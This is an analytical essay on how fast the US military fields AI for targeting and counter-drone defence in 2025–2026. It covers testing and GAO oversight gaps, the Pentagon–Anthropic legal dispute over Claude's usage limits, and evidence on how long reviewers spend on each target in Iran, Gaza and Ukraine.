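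AI could do some of the checking. According to the doctrine, software will compare data from several sensors to confirm what one of them has detected. Targeting experts told Bloomberg that better-connected systems might also compare a proposed target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. Such a check could take seconds. It would use some of the time AI saves to improve the decision, and would lengthen deliberation only in doubtful cases.

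The Pentagon replied publicly that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own. This need not contradict the doctrine, because the reply describes the present and the chapter describes a possible future. But officials can still decide which decisions count as "critical". The Joint Staff said that the revision followed a multi-year process that drew on exercises and wargames. If so, at least part of the work began before Hegseth's strategy, and the interest in faster targeting predates the current leadership.

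### Counting delay as a risk

The memorandum on counter-drone weapons that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 shows in more detail how an order can change the behaviour of the officials who approve weapons. Drones had repeatedly flown over US bases without permission. A December 2025 policy had already given commanders on the spot more discretion, and it replaced about ten older memoranda, according to the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*. The new memorandum deals with an earlier stage, when forces are still waiting for permission to use the equipment.

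Approval authorities now have to treat delay as an operational risk. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes the rule as one of five principles, under which commanders weigh the risk of waiting alongside the risk of using the system. The rule is sound in itself, because an official who ignores the harm from delay will choose more tests even when waiting does more harm than the tests prevent. In an invented example, going without a weapon for a month causes 1 unit of expected harm from drone attacks, and hitting a friendly aircraft would cause 300 units. If another month of tests reduced the chance of the weapon ever hitting a friendly aircraft from 6 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, it would prevent 1.5 units of expected harm, so it would be better to wait. If it reduced the chance only from 3 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, it would prevent 0.6 units, so it would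 be better to field the weapon now.

Hegseth's procedure makes the risk of delay more visible than the risk of haste. An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon-led body that coordinates defence against drones. If an authority has not acted within 30 days, the requester notifies the secretary's office. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth, in a corrected version of 5 November, told officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The department's published summary mentions no matching record for an approval that turns out to be hasty, so an official who thinks the arguments are evenly balanced has a personal reason to approve.

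Some of the changes save time without removing much human judgement. If one service has approved a system for a certain use, other services should rely on its documents, and a weapons safety review need not be repeated unless a material change creates a new risk. Sensors that only listen or watch no longer need an extensive legal review. Officials may also grant interim approval when tests point to "low or manageable" risk, so that troops can use a system while the paperwork continues. "Manageable" is open to interpretation, and an interim approval is hard to withdraw once a base depends on the equipment.

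According to the release reproduced by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, the memorandum leaves the rules for using counter-drone systems unchanged and permits no compromise of public safety. The memorandum therefore cuts the time for review before the systems are fielded, but a guard who sees a drone must still follow the same rules. The guard may even gain time for judgement, because a base with a working radar and jammer can spot a drone earlier and has more ways to respond than a base still waiting for approval.

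Another correction in November changed the process for legal reviews. The earlier version had given a deputy general counsel a part in coordinating them. The corrected version sends completed reviews to the department's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. The Pentagon did not explain the change. The new route puts a lawyer from the task force, which wants faster fielding, between the reviewers and the general counsel, though that adviser may also know the weapons better than anyone else.

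Officials also used rhetoric that recalls the January strategy. A spokesperson said the task force "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving ...", according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). The spokesperson treated the speed of drones and the speed of approvals as parts of one problem, but they are only loosely connected, since a drone crosses a base in minutes whether the defences took ten days or ten months to approve.

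### A command for autonomous warfare

Two days after signing the counter-drone memorandum, Hegseth announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots across the armed forces. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. He pointed to Ukraine, where drones cause an estimated 70 percent of Russian casualties. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that, as a lesson from the war, he wants a system in which soldiers, engineers and entrepreneurs learn from operations and adapt their equipment quickly.

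The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a one-page memorandum of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the target for the command's first operational capability. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. A new unified command needs a statute, and officials were due to discuss its powers with Congress by the end of 2026. According to the memorandum, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act. The project could therefore go ahead in some form without the debate a new law would require.

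The approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems rapidly and to win "the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more on stopping a weapon than the weapon costs. It does not specify when a person must approve an attack, but mission statements do not usually include such a rule, and Directive 3000.09 would apply to the command's weapons. The emphasis on numbers still matters for deliberation because an operator with fifty drones, unlike an operator with one, can think about each target only if the drones attack rarely or wait for permission.

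### China, Russia and US allies

The Chinese military calls the coming form of war "intelligentized", meaning that AI is used throughout weapons, intelligence and command. China's 2019 defence white paper said this kind of war was "on the horizon" and cited other powers' investment in new technology as a reason to modernise. China takes a more cautious tone in its diplomacy. Its position paper for a UN weapons conference in 2021 urged states to keep weapons under human control and not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. The paper does not show how much autonomy the Chinese military gives its own systems.

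Some Chinese experts share the Western worry about fast decisions. Gregory Allen, an American analyst who met Chinese officials and scholars, reported in his 2019 study *Understanding China's AI Strategy* that some of them feared AI would make misperception and unintended escalation more likely. Those conversations are several years old and are weak evidence of current policy, but they suggest that mutual restraint would have some supporters in China if its leaders believed the United States would reciprocate.

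More public evidence exists about Chinese equipment than about Chinese rules. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student project for the UN's disarmament research institute, lists experiments with drone swarms and land-based "robot wolves", as well as a combat vehicle that the state-owned firm Norinco built around the language model DeepSeek. It also cites a Brookings assessment that outsiders cannot judge with confidence how mature such systems are or whether China has fielded them. US officials who base their plans on headlines may therefore be trying to keep up with systems that are still prototypes.

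In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The students mistakenly describe this as an agreement to prohibit AI control of autonomous weapons. Neither government has accepted a comparable limit on conventional weapons. At an international summit on military AI in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration on responsible use, but the United States and China declined.

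US allies also write about speed, but in milder language. The UK's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 proposed a "digital targeting web" for 2027 to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons. The government promised over £1 billion for it, and John Healey, then defence secretary, argued that forces that innovate faster than their adversaries would win future wars. Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets. That phrase is about as open to interpretation as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment".

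NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025, six months after setting out what it needed, and described the purchase as one of the fastest in its history. Buying a system that an ally already uses can save months without skipping any tests, if the buyer will use it in a similar way. But the purchase spreads one supplier's way of ranking targets across the alliance, so a fault in that method could affect many headquarters.

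France gives reasons similar to Hegseth's but sets fewer deadlines. Grantland and colleagues describe a 2019 defence ministry report that warned that failing to adopt AI would mean missing a technological turning point and losing operational advantage. They quote no French order to waive requirements. France has since created a military AI agency and plans to invest €2 billion by 2030. It presents the effort as compatible with international humanitarian law, but Grantland and colleagues see a risk of over-reliance on decision support where the standards for testing and oversight remain unclear.

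Russia shows how little a strategy paper may reveal. Grantland and colleagues describe the country as adapting during the war in Ukraine with software for particular battlefield jobs. A program called Glaz extracts coordinates from drone video, Groza calculates range and firing data for artillery, and ZOV Maps shows units their own positions. These programs are meant to let commanders direct drones and guns faster. By 2025 Russia was also collecting video, strike results and data on individual operators' performance on a large scale to improve its tactics. Russian officials have admitted that they are about one and a half to two years behind Ukraine, a more specific claim about a rival's lead than any in the US documents.

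None of this required a published promise about speed or a rule about human judgement. Software that copies coordinates from a video may remove only clerical delay, as the 82nd Airborne Division hoped to do, or it may lead guns to fire before anyone has asked who is at those coordinates. Which it does depends on what Russian officers do between the two programs, and they have not published that. The American record is fuller partly because US officials publish and leak more, so comparing documents will tend to make the United States look like the most eager competitor even if it isn't.

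## What happens to testing when military AI is fielded fast?

Officials who must field an AI model sooner will try to save time on its security approval, integration and testing. Faster paperwork does little harm, but shorter tests may miss faults that troops or civilians then encounter.

### What a review is meant to find

A model can fail when a battlefield differs from its training data. Paul Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds* gives an example. Engineers working for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent days training a system to detect approaching Marines, then challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted across the ground, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The engineers had trained the system on people walking, and more tests of that kind would not have exposed the fault.

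The Marines were also trying to fool the machine, as an enemy would. Realistic testing therefore needs people who play the enemy and use decoys, camouflage, jamming and false data. It also needs ordinary troops to operate the system, because they may use it in ways its engineers never intended. Owen Daniels, a researcher at Georgetown University, said in the Military Times article *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) that people can exercise judgement over a military AI system only if they understand its operating boundaries, which they learn through testing and training.

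Lawyers also need the test results to review new weapons. Under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, member states must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its own policy requires legal reviews of weapons. A lawyer may conclude that forces can use a weapon at sea but not in a city, where it confuses buses with military lorries. The lawyer has little basis for that conclusion if nobody has tested the weapon in a city.

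### Why a new model needs new tests

Showing that a serious error is rare takes many trials. If a system makes a dangerous error with probability *p* in each trial, its chance of passing *n* independent trials without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. A tester who sees no errors in 500 trials can therefore be 95 percent confident only that the error rate is below about 0.6 percent, or 1 in 167. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without an error.

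Suppose a unit can run 500 realistic trials a month. If it keeps one model for six months, it can run 3,000 trials on that model. If it replaces the model every month, it can run only 500 on each and knows much less about the one it is using.

Test results from before an update still have some value, especially if the update is small, and engineers can run the new model on thousands of recorded scenes overnight. But recorded scenes don't include an enemy who adapts or an operator who misreads the screen. An update can also improve the average result while introducing a new fault. In a hypothetical example, an update cuts misidentifications from 5 to 3 percent overall but raises the share of ambulances labelled as military vehicles from 1 to 4 percent. Testers would notice this only if they counted ambulances separately.

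A model needs checking even if nobody replaces it. In 2022, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, warned that deployed AI needs continuous monitoring because new data may harm its performance, according to HS Today's *‘Critical Oversight, Resources, and Provisions’ Needed for DoD Acquisitions*.

### Fewer independent testers

Developers test whether a system meets its specification, while operational testers check whether troops can use it successfully in realistic conditions. In 1983 Congress created an independent Pentagon office to oversee operational tests, so that the people who build and buy a weapon would not be the only ones to judge it. The office approves test plans for major programmes and reports its findings to Congress before full production begins.

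In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant functions that the law did not require, and he expected to save over $300 million a year. The armed services still run their own operational tests, and if he was right that the functions were redundant, the loss may be modest. But with half the staff, the office must oversee fewer programmes or examine each less closely, which means less scrutiny from people who do not depend on a programme's success.

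Congress then required the department to set up a team by June 2026 to assess and oversee AI models, under section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. The team has until June 2027 to produce a common assessment framework. Hegseth's January strategy, by contrast, called for a schedule that lets the department deploy models within 30 days of their public release. AI companies could release several generations of models before the framework is due.

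### What GAO found

In its report to Congress of 14 October 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO examined the Pentagon's internal checks. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each, including projects for automatic target recognition. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. Officials thought the true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*.

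GAO compared the projects with six "responsible AI" tenets from a 2021 Pentagon memorandum. The tenets, which include verification and real-time monitoring, are guidance. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the document was "not a department instruction" (carried by KJZZ as *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets. Seven expected someone to continuously monitor the system after deployment, and three did not know whether anyone would. All ten organisations had taken at least one step towards governing their project, and nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to.

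The number of projects with known risks is hard to interpret. A team that looks carefully will usually find some risks, so the four teams that had identified none may have safe systems or may not have looked hard enough. The answers about monitoring are more worrying, because the case for fielding early depends on somebody catching the remaining faults later.

A survey of ten officials cannot show how common these problems are, and GAO warned against generalising from it. GAO selected the ten projects, and even if it had drawn them at random, three out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The officials described their own projects, and we cannot tell from their answers how often a system fails or how much harm a failure would do. Some projects were also at an early stage, when monitoring plans might reasonably be incomplete.

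The survey cannot measure the effect of Hegseth's January strategy either, because it ran from June to August 2025. Some weaknesses are older than his tenure. The council that coordinates responsible AI stopped meeting in late 2024 and resumed only in August 2025. Officials said other work had taken priority, including guidance on generative AI. During the gap, four of the surveyed organisations ran into problems that they thought collaboration could have eased. In its 2022 implementation plan, the Department of Defense had told the council to adopt a charter, but GAO found that the council still had none.

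The department has little capacity to fix these weaknesses. By February 2026 it had filled three of the ten authorised posts in its Responsible AI Division, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill more during a reorganisation. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were unfinished. The department agreed to write a charter and address the staffing problem, but a GAO representative told NPR that it had done neither by 22 October. Three Democratic senators had complained in September that defence agencies were putting faster adoption ahead of "effective governance", Military Times reported.

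The reorganisation also means that, since August 2025, the head of the AI office has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary of defense. The under secretary runs the board that can waive requirements slowing AI projects. One person can weigh speed against safety, but may have less reason than a separate overseer to defend a slow test.

GAO argues that responsible AI can speed adoption because troops take up a system more quickly when they have reason to trust it. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports its warning that the missing charter and staff could slow fielding. In Hegseth's strategy, however, responsible AI now means using models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

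### A demonstration is not a test

Hegseth's seven flagship AI projects had until July 2026 to hold a first demonstration. GenAI.mil, which gives staff access to commercial AI models, is past that stage. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said it had grown from 80,000 users in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, according to *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026). It is unclear whether the other six projects met the deadline. In June, the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents for targeting, but that does not mean troops had tried it.

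A successful demonstration is only limited evidence that a system is safe. Its organisers want to show that the system can work, so they have reason to choose conditions that suit it, while testers look for conditions in which it fails. User numbers are also limited evidence, since 1.5 million people may use a tool without anyone recording how often it misleads them.

### Who may decide that a system is not ready?

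The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over Claude is partly about whether a supplier can refuse uses it considers its product unfit for. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. That September it demanded the model for "all lawful uses". In a court petition summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

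Only the weapons restriction is based on readiness, since Anthropic considers today's AI too unreliable for such weapons. The surveillance restriction would make sense even for a model that never made a mistake. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the military must make operational decisions and said the two restrictions concerned "high-level usage areas".

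The Pentagon held that once it acquires a technology, it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) adds that the Pentagon would not let private vendors dictate how it operates.

A supplier has watched its model fail in thousands of tests and may know of weaknesses that a customer would take months to find, while the military knows the weapon, the enemy and the safeguards around the model. An exclusion for all autonomous weapons doesn't account for these details and might rule out a use in which the model performs well. A company also answers to its owners rather than to voters. But the department that would judge readiness is in a hurry and has cut the staff of its independent test office.

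When the talks failed in February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label officials had historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes.

Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for criticising it publicly and had not given the company a proper chance to respond. The government had argued that Anthropic might keep backdoor access to its models, but Lin found that Anthropic had no such access to models in national security systems. She added that the Defense Department was "undisputedly free" to choose another supplier, as quoted in MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is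 Illegal*.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on the designation under the other statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that the department "reasonably feared" the company might alter the model to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorised. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that only the company's conduct mattered under this law. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government.

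Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to reconsider. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The matter was still open on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

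The courts were deciding what the government may do to a supplier that refuses, not whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon. Even a final victory for Anthropic would therefore not settle who decides whether a system is ready for use. The Pentagon could still buy from Anthropic's competitors. On 1 May it announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their tools on classified networks for "lawful operational use".

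The dispute may still affect what other suppliers disclose. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports Anthropic's claim that the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. A competitor that doubts its own model now has a financial reason to keep quiet. It could report faults privately without restricting how the model is used, and the Pentagon would benefit from making that easy.

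### The case for fielding early

The old process for approving weapons was slow. GAO estimated in 2025 that major US weapon programmes took almost 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability. An AI model chosen at the start would be obsolete long before the end. Attempts to speed it up have a mixed record, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published in December 2026, warns that the armed services' latest reforms may miss their goals. Civilian agencies face the problem too. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), agencies name traditional purchasing timetables as an obstacle to buying AI.

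Delays in fielding equipment can also kill. In February 2005, Marines in Iraq urgently requested 1,169 armoured vehicles designed to survive roadside bombs. The Pentagon did not make buying them a top priority until 2007, and its inspector general later found that Marine Corps officials had failed to act on the request. Meanwhile, troops patrolled in less protected vehicles. When the Pentagon did hurry, it bought vehicles before testing was finished and fixed some faults afterwards.

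The comparison with AI is limited because the Marines who wanted the vehicles would also have suffered from their defects, and a faulty axle is easy to notice. An error in targeting software may kill people who never accepted the risk, and the software's users may not learn of the error unless somebody investigates the strike. The argument against delay is strongest for defensive systems, such as a jammer for a base under drone attack, when troops have nothing better.

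Field use also reveals faults that no test range can reproduce. An enemy changes its camouflage after seeing what a system detects, and operators develop shortcuts after months of routine. Waiting for a complete test makes little sense if conditions will have changed before it ends. A force that updates its software within days of finding a fault may be safer than one that tested for a year but cannot change its software afterward.

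### Which tests can wait

Whether a test can safely follow deployment depends mostly on whether anyone can undo the harm if the system fails it.

| What testers need to know | Can the answer wait until troops use the system? |
|---|---|
| Does a drafting tool save staff time? | Yes, if people check the drafts and can stop using it |
| How do operators' habits change over several months? | It has to, though early trials can reveal obvious misuse |
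| How will an enemy adapt? | Partly: testers can try known tricks first, then watch for new ones |
| Does a weapon recognise friendly aircraft and ambulances? | No, because the first error may kill |
| Can an operator stop an attack in time? | No, because troops may need the control on the first day |
| Is the weapon lawful in its intended use? | No, and a material change may require another review |

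Forces can gain field experience with a new model at less risk by running it alongside the old one. The crew acts only on the old model's output, and analysts compare the two. This exposes the new model to real weather, sensors and enemies before anyone relies on it. But the trial needs staff and computing power, and it cannot show how the crew would behave if they trusted the new model. Forces can learn some of this by first giving the model to one unit for a limited task.

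Postponing a test is reasonable only if somebody will run it later and can act on the result. That requires a named person to watch for errors, a record of what the system recommended and a way to withdraw the system. Withdrawal can be difficult even when leaders want it. Weeks after Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic, the Pentagon was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran because the model was "deeply embedded" in military systems, according to a Washington Post report quoted in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. If testers had found a dangerous fault in Claude during those weeks, commanders would have had to choose between using a model they knew was faulty and fighting without a tool their staff depended on.

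## Is the time AI saves spent on review or on more strikes?

Before the US military had the Maven Smart System, 97 percent of its intelligence analysts' work was gathering data and about 3 percent was analysing it, according to Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel who was the first director of Project Maven, the programme that produced the system. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes his March 2026 remark to explain what the software is for. If a machine does most of the gathering, people could spend much longer asking whether a target is what it seems, who else is nearby and whether the strike can wait.

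Cukor's percentages were rough, and he was praising a system he had helped to create, but they show how large the gain could be. Suppose an analyst spends 97 minutes gathering data on a target and 3 minutes analysing it, and software cuts the gathering to 10 minutes. The analyst could now spend 90 minutes on analysis, thirty times as long as before, or keep to 3 minutes and get through nearly eight targets in the time one used to take. In the second case, each target would get as much thought as before, but at the same error rate the analyst would make nearly eight times as many mistakes in that time.

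AI could also improve decisions without giving people more time to make them. Before Maven, analysts sometimes compared printouts from terminals in different places. Maven puts drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one map, along with the positions of friendly forces and civilians, so a commander may notice when two sources conflict. It also searches material that nobody would otherwise look at. The technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". This is possible because users can check the software's labels on screen, but it depends on how often they do.

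If commanders were using the time AI saves for judgement, their records should show reviewers spending more minutes on each target than before AI. They should also show more strikes rejected or postponed because of problems found in checks, and fewer civilian deaths per strike on comparable targets. Neither the US nor the Israeli military has published such figures.

The limited evidence on harm is not encouraging. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. A rise in deaths does not by itself show whether the time saved went to review or to more strikes, because deaths can rise even when a force reviews each strike more carefully, if it also carries out more strikes or fights in more crowded places.

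### What the Army's exercises measured

The best-known figures on Maven's efficiency come from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which practises targeting in the Scarlet Dragon exercises. According to the US Department of War, these began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise. They grew to include live fire at practice targets.

Probasco (2024) reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of one from the 2003 Iraq war that had the support of more than 2,000. She and her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors, whom she does not name, and watched an exercise in June 2023. She studied how the Army developed the software and left out operational details because the system was in use. Outsiders therefore can't tell how the corps measured performance, or whether the two cells faced equally difficult targets and made equally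 few mistakes. Real targets may also have families living next to them, unlike targets on a practice range.

Probasco reports that AI allowed the same targeting performance with about a hundredth of the people. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe this as a hundredfold cut in the time needed for accurate targeting, but the comparison is of staff, not time. An army could move some of the staff it saves to review, but Probasco instead describes a hope among army leaders that units would make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour. Decisions to dismiss a target count as well as decisions to choose one, so a unit could reach 1,000 without choosing 1,000 targets. But if 20 people shared the work and each decision needed only one of them, they would have 72 seconds for each.

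The corps held an exercise named after this goal in June 2023. The U.S. Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* gives its purpose as making sure that the corps' data was ready, which is different from testing whether the decisions were good. More favourably to the case for AI, the article also reports that the new software allowed the corps to complete its approval and review of sensitive targets within two hours. Two hours is much longer than 72 seconds, which suggests that the corps treated difficult targets separately. However, the article presents the two hours as an achievement in speed, and staff may have spent part of that time passing files between offices.

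### Who counted the targets in Iran?

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Three figures from the campaign are now standard evidence of how AI affects the pace of military operations, although they don't all measure the same thing.

| Figure | Who gave it | What it probably counts |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 in the first 24 hours | US Central Command | Targets struck |
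| 13,000 in 38 days | US Central Command | Targets struck |
| 5,000 in one day | Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which ran much of Maven | Targets the system could process |

Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, announced the first figure publicly. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, mentions this in an interview, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026). The Washington Post also wrote of targets struck, in a report that The News International ran as *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). But War on the Rocks reports that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets in the same period. If both descriptions were exact, commanders would have struck practically everything the software proposed. Writers have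 probably used one number for two different steps, proposing targets and striking them.

Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* takes the larger total from Central Command, which had counted more than 13,000 targets struck by 9 April. War on the Rocks calls them "strikes" and cites Pentagon data. Both counts therefore come from the military that carried out the bombing. The difference in wording could matter, because one target may need several strikes.

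The evidence for 5,000 targets a day is much weaker. Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 targets a day*, a summary of an extract from Manson's book, says American forces went from "hitting" under 100 targets a day before Maven to 1,000 with computer vision and 5,000 with large language models. GZERO Media (2026), also drawing on Manson, writes instead that the system could "process" these numbers. CSIS attributes the claim of a fivefold gain from language models to a single anonymous NGA official.

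The word "process" fits the strike figures better. The campaign averaged 342 strikes a day, about a third of the opening day's figure. At 5,000 a day, it would have reached 13,000 strikes in less than three days. A single day with 5,000 strikes is still possible, but none of these accounts gives a date for it.

It is also unclear how much AI contributed to the pace of strikes. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but experts cited by RTÉ put it at roughly twice the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. If they are right, US forces reached about half the pace in 2003 without Maven, though with far more staff. CSIS may have been comparing the day with smaller campaigns, in which forces had to find targets as they went along. Manson cautioned that the number of strikes "doesn't have to be because of AI".

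### How much of the review happened before the war?

A military that carries out a thousand strikes in a day does not necessarily review them all that day. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes how the US military plans an air campaign. A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and a list of places that forces must not strike. A weapons specialist matches targets with munitions, and a lawyer advises on the consequences. Planners turn the database into a war plan, which operations staff use to write orders for aircrews. Much of this work can happen weeks or months before the bombing starts, when nobody is short of time.

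However, Hvylya's *1,000 targets in 24 hours* cites an unnamed source who told the Washington Post that Maven and Claude had turned "weeks-long battle planning into real-time operations". If so, staff did more of the planning during the fighting and may have reviewed targets in a busy command post rather than a quiet office. One sentence from an anonymous source doesn't show how many targets this affected.

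Officers who have spoken on the record mostly value the saved time because it lets forces act faster. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI let planners do hours or days of work in seconds. Defense One describes this as helping US forces move faster than the enemy can react. Brigadier General John Cogbill, the command's deputy director of operations, told Manson that "shortening kill chains is universally good". That is true when the time saved is hours that staff spent copying coordinates, but removing a check also shortens a kill chain.

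Some testimony suggests that checks have become less thorough. Manson told GZERO Media about an unnamed army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first, then found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared on his screen, with little idea why the machine had flagged them. This is only one soldier's experience, and accepting a potential target is an earlier step than approving a strike. Defense One uses the bombing of a girls' school in Minab to argue more broadly that targeting now moves faster than people can validate it, but one failure, however serious, can't show how often this happens.

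### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

A much more specific claim about review time comes from Israel's war in Gaza, where the Israeli army used two AI decision-support systems, Gospel and Lavender. Gospel mainly proposes buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender uses databases of suspected fighters to flag individual people.

Gospel sharply increased the number of proposed targets. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said that intelligence staff had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, while Gospel produced 100 in a day during the 2021 conflict. Forces attacked half of those. His on-the-record account separates proposed targets from those struck, unlike most of the figures from Iran. It leaves open why forces did not attack the other half. Reviewers may have rejected them, or pilots may not have reached them before the fighting ended.

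In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that an AI system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The army denied using AI to identify militants and called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence. It said analysts had to verify independently that each target met the legal definition, but did not say how long they spent doing so.

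Kahn and colleagues consider the reports of checks lasting seconds "likely incorrect", citing later reporting by the Washington Post. They attribute the pattern of strikes to how much confidence in a target commanders required before attacking. They say this in a footnote without setting out the evidence, because the controversy was outside the scope of their study. The public record does not establish a typical review time, since it consists of claims by anonymous officers, the response of an army with an interest in denying them, and a brief scholarly judgement in the army's favour.

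If the reported figures were right, a shortage of staff would hardly explain the haste. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes 206 hours. Spending 20 minutes on each name would take about 12,300 hours, which 50 people working 12-hour shifts could complete in three weeks. Checking again just before an attack who was in the building would take more time. But the calculation suggests that the army would have chosen 20-second checks because of its view of what a review was for, not because the list was too long.

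### Ukraine's shorter window

Ukraine has less freedom to choose its own pace, because Russian guns and launchers can fire and then move. A witness told a US congressional hearing in September 2026 that targeting decisions in Ukraine now take minutes instead of hours (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Kahn and colleagues list three Ukrainian systems, Delta, GIS Arta and Kropyva, that combine battlefield data and recommend actions. The American system Maven has also helped, finding more than 260 potential targets for Ukraine on one day in 2022, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book.

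The witness did not say how long each step took, so it is unclear how much of the lost time was deliberation. If the hours were spent passing reports from drone operators to gun crews, faster delivery may leave more room for judgement, because an officer who receives a position two minutes old can ask for another look before the target moves, rather than guessing where it has gone after two hours. The shift to minutes is worrying if officers used to spend part of those hours confirming what the target was and no longer do.

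### How long each target gets

Armed forces don't publish review times, so this example is invented. Suppose a headquarters has twenty reviewers who each work one 12-hour shift a day, for a total of 14,400 minutes a day.

| Targets to review in a day | Average time for each |
|---|---|
| 342, the daily average of the Iran campaign | 42 minutes |
| 1,000, the number on its first day | 14.4 minutes |
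| 5,000, the capacity claimed for Maven | 2.9 minutes |

Fourteen minutes may be enough to look at recent images of a missile depot in the desert and read the intelligence on it. A reviewer with three minutes can do little more than read a summary. These averages count the time reviewers spend eating, resting and attending briefings as review time.

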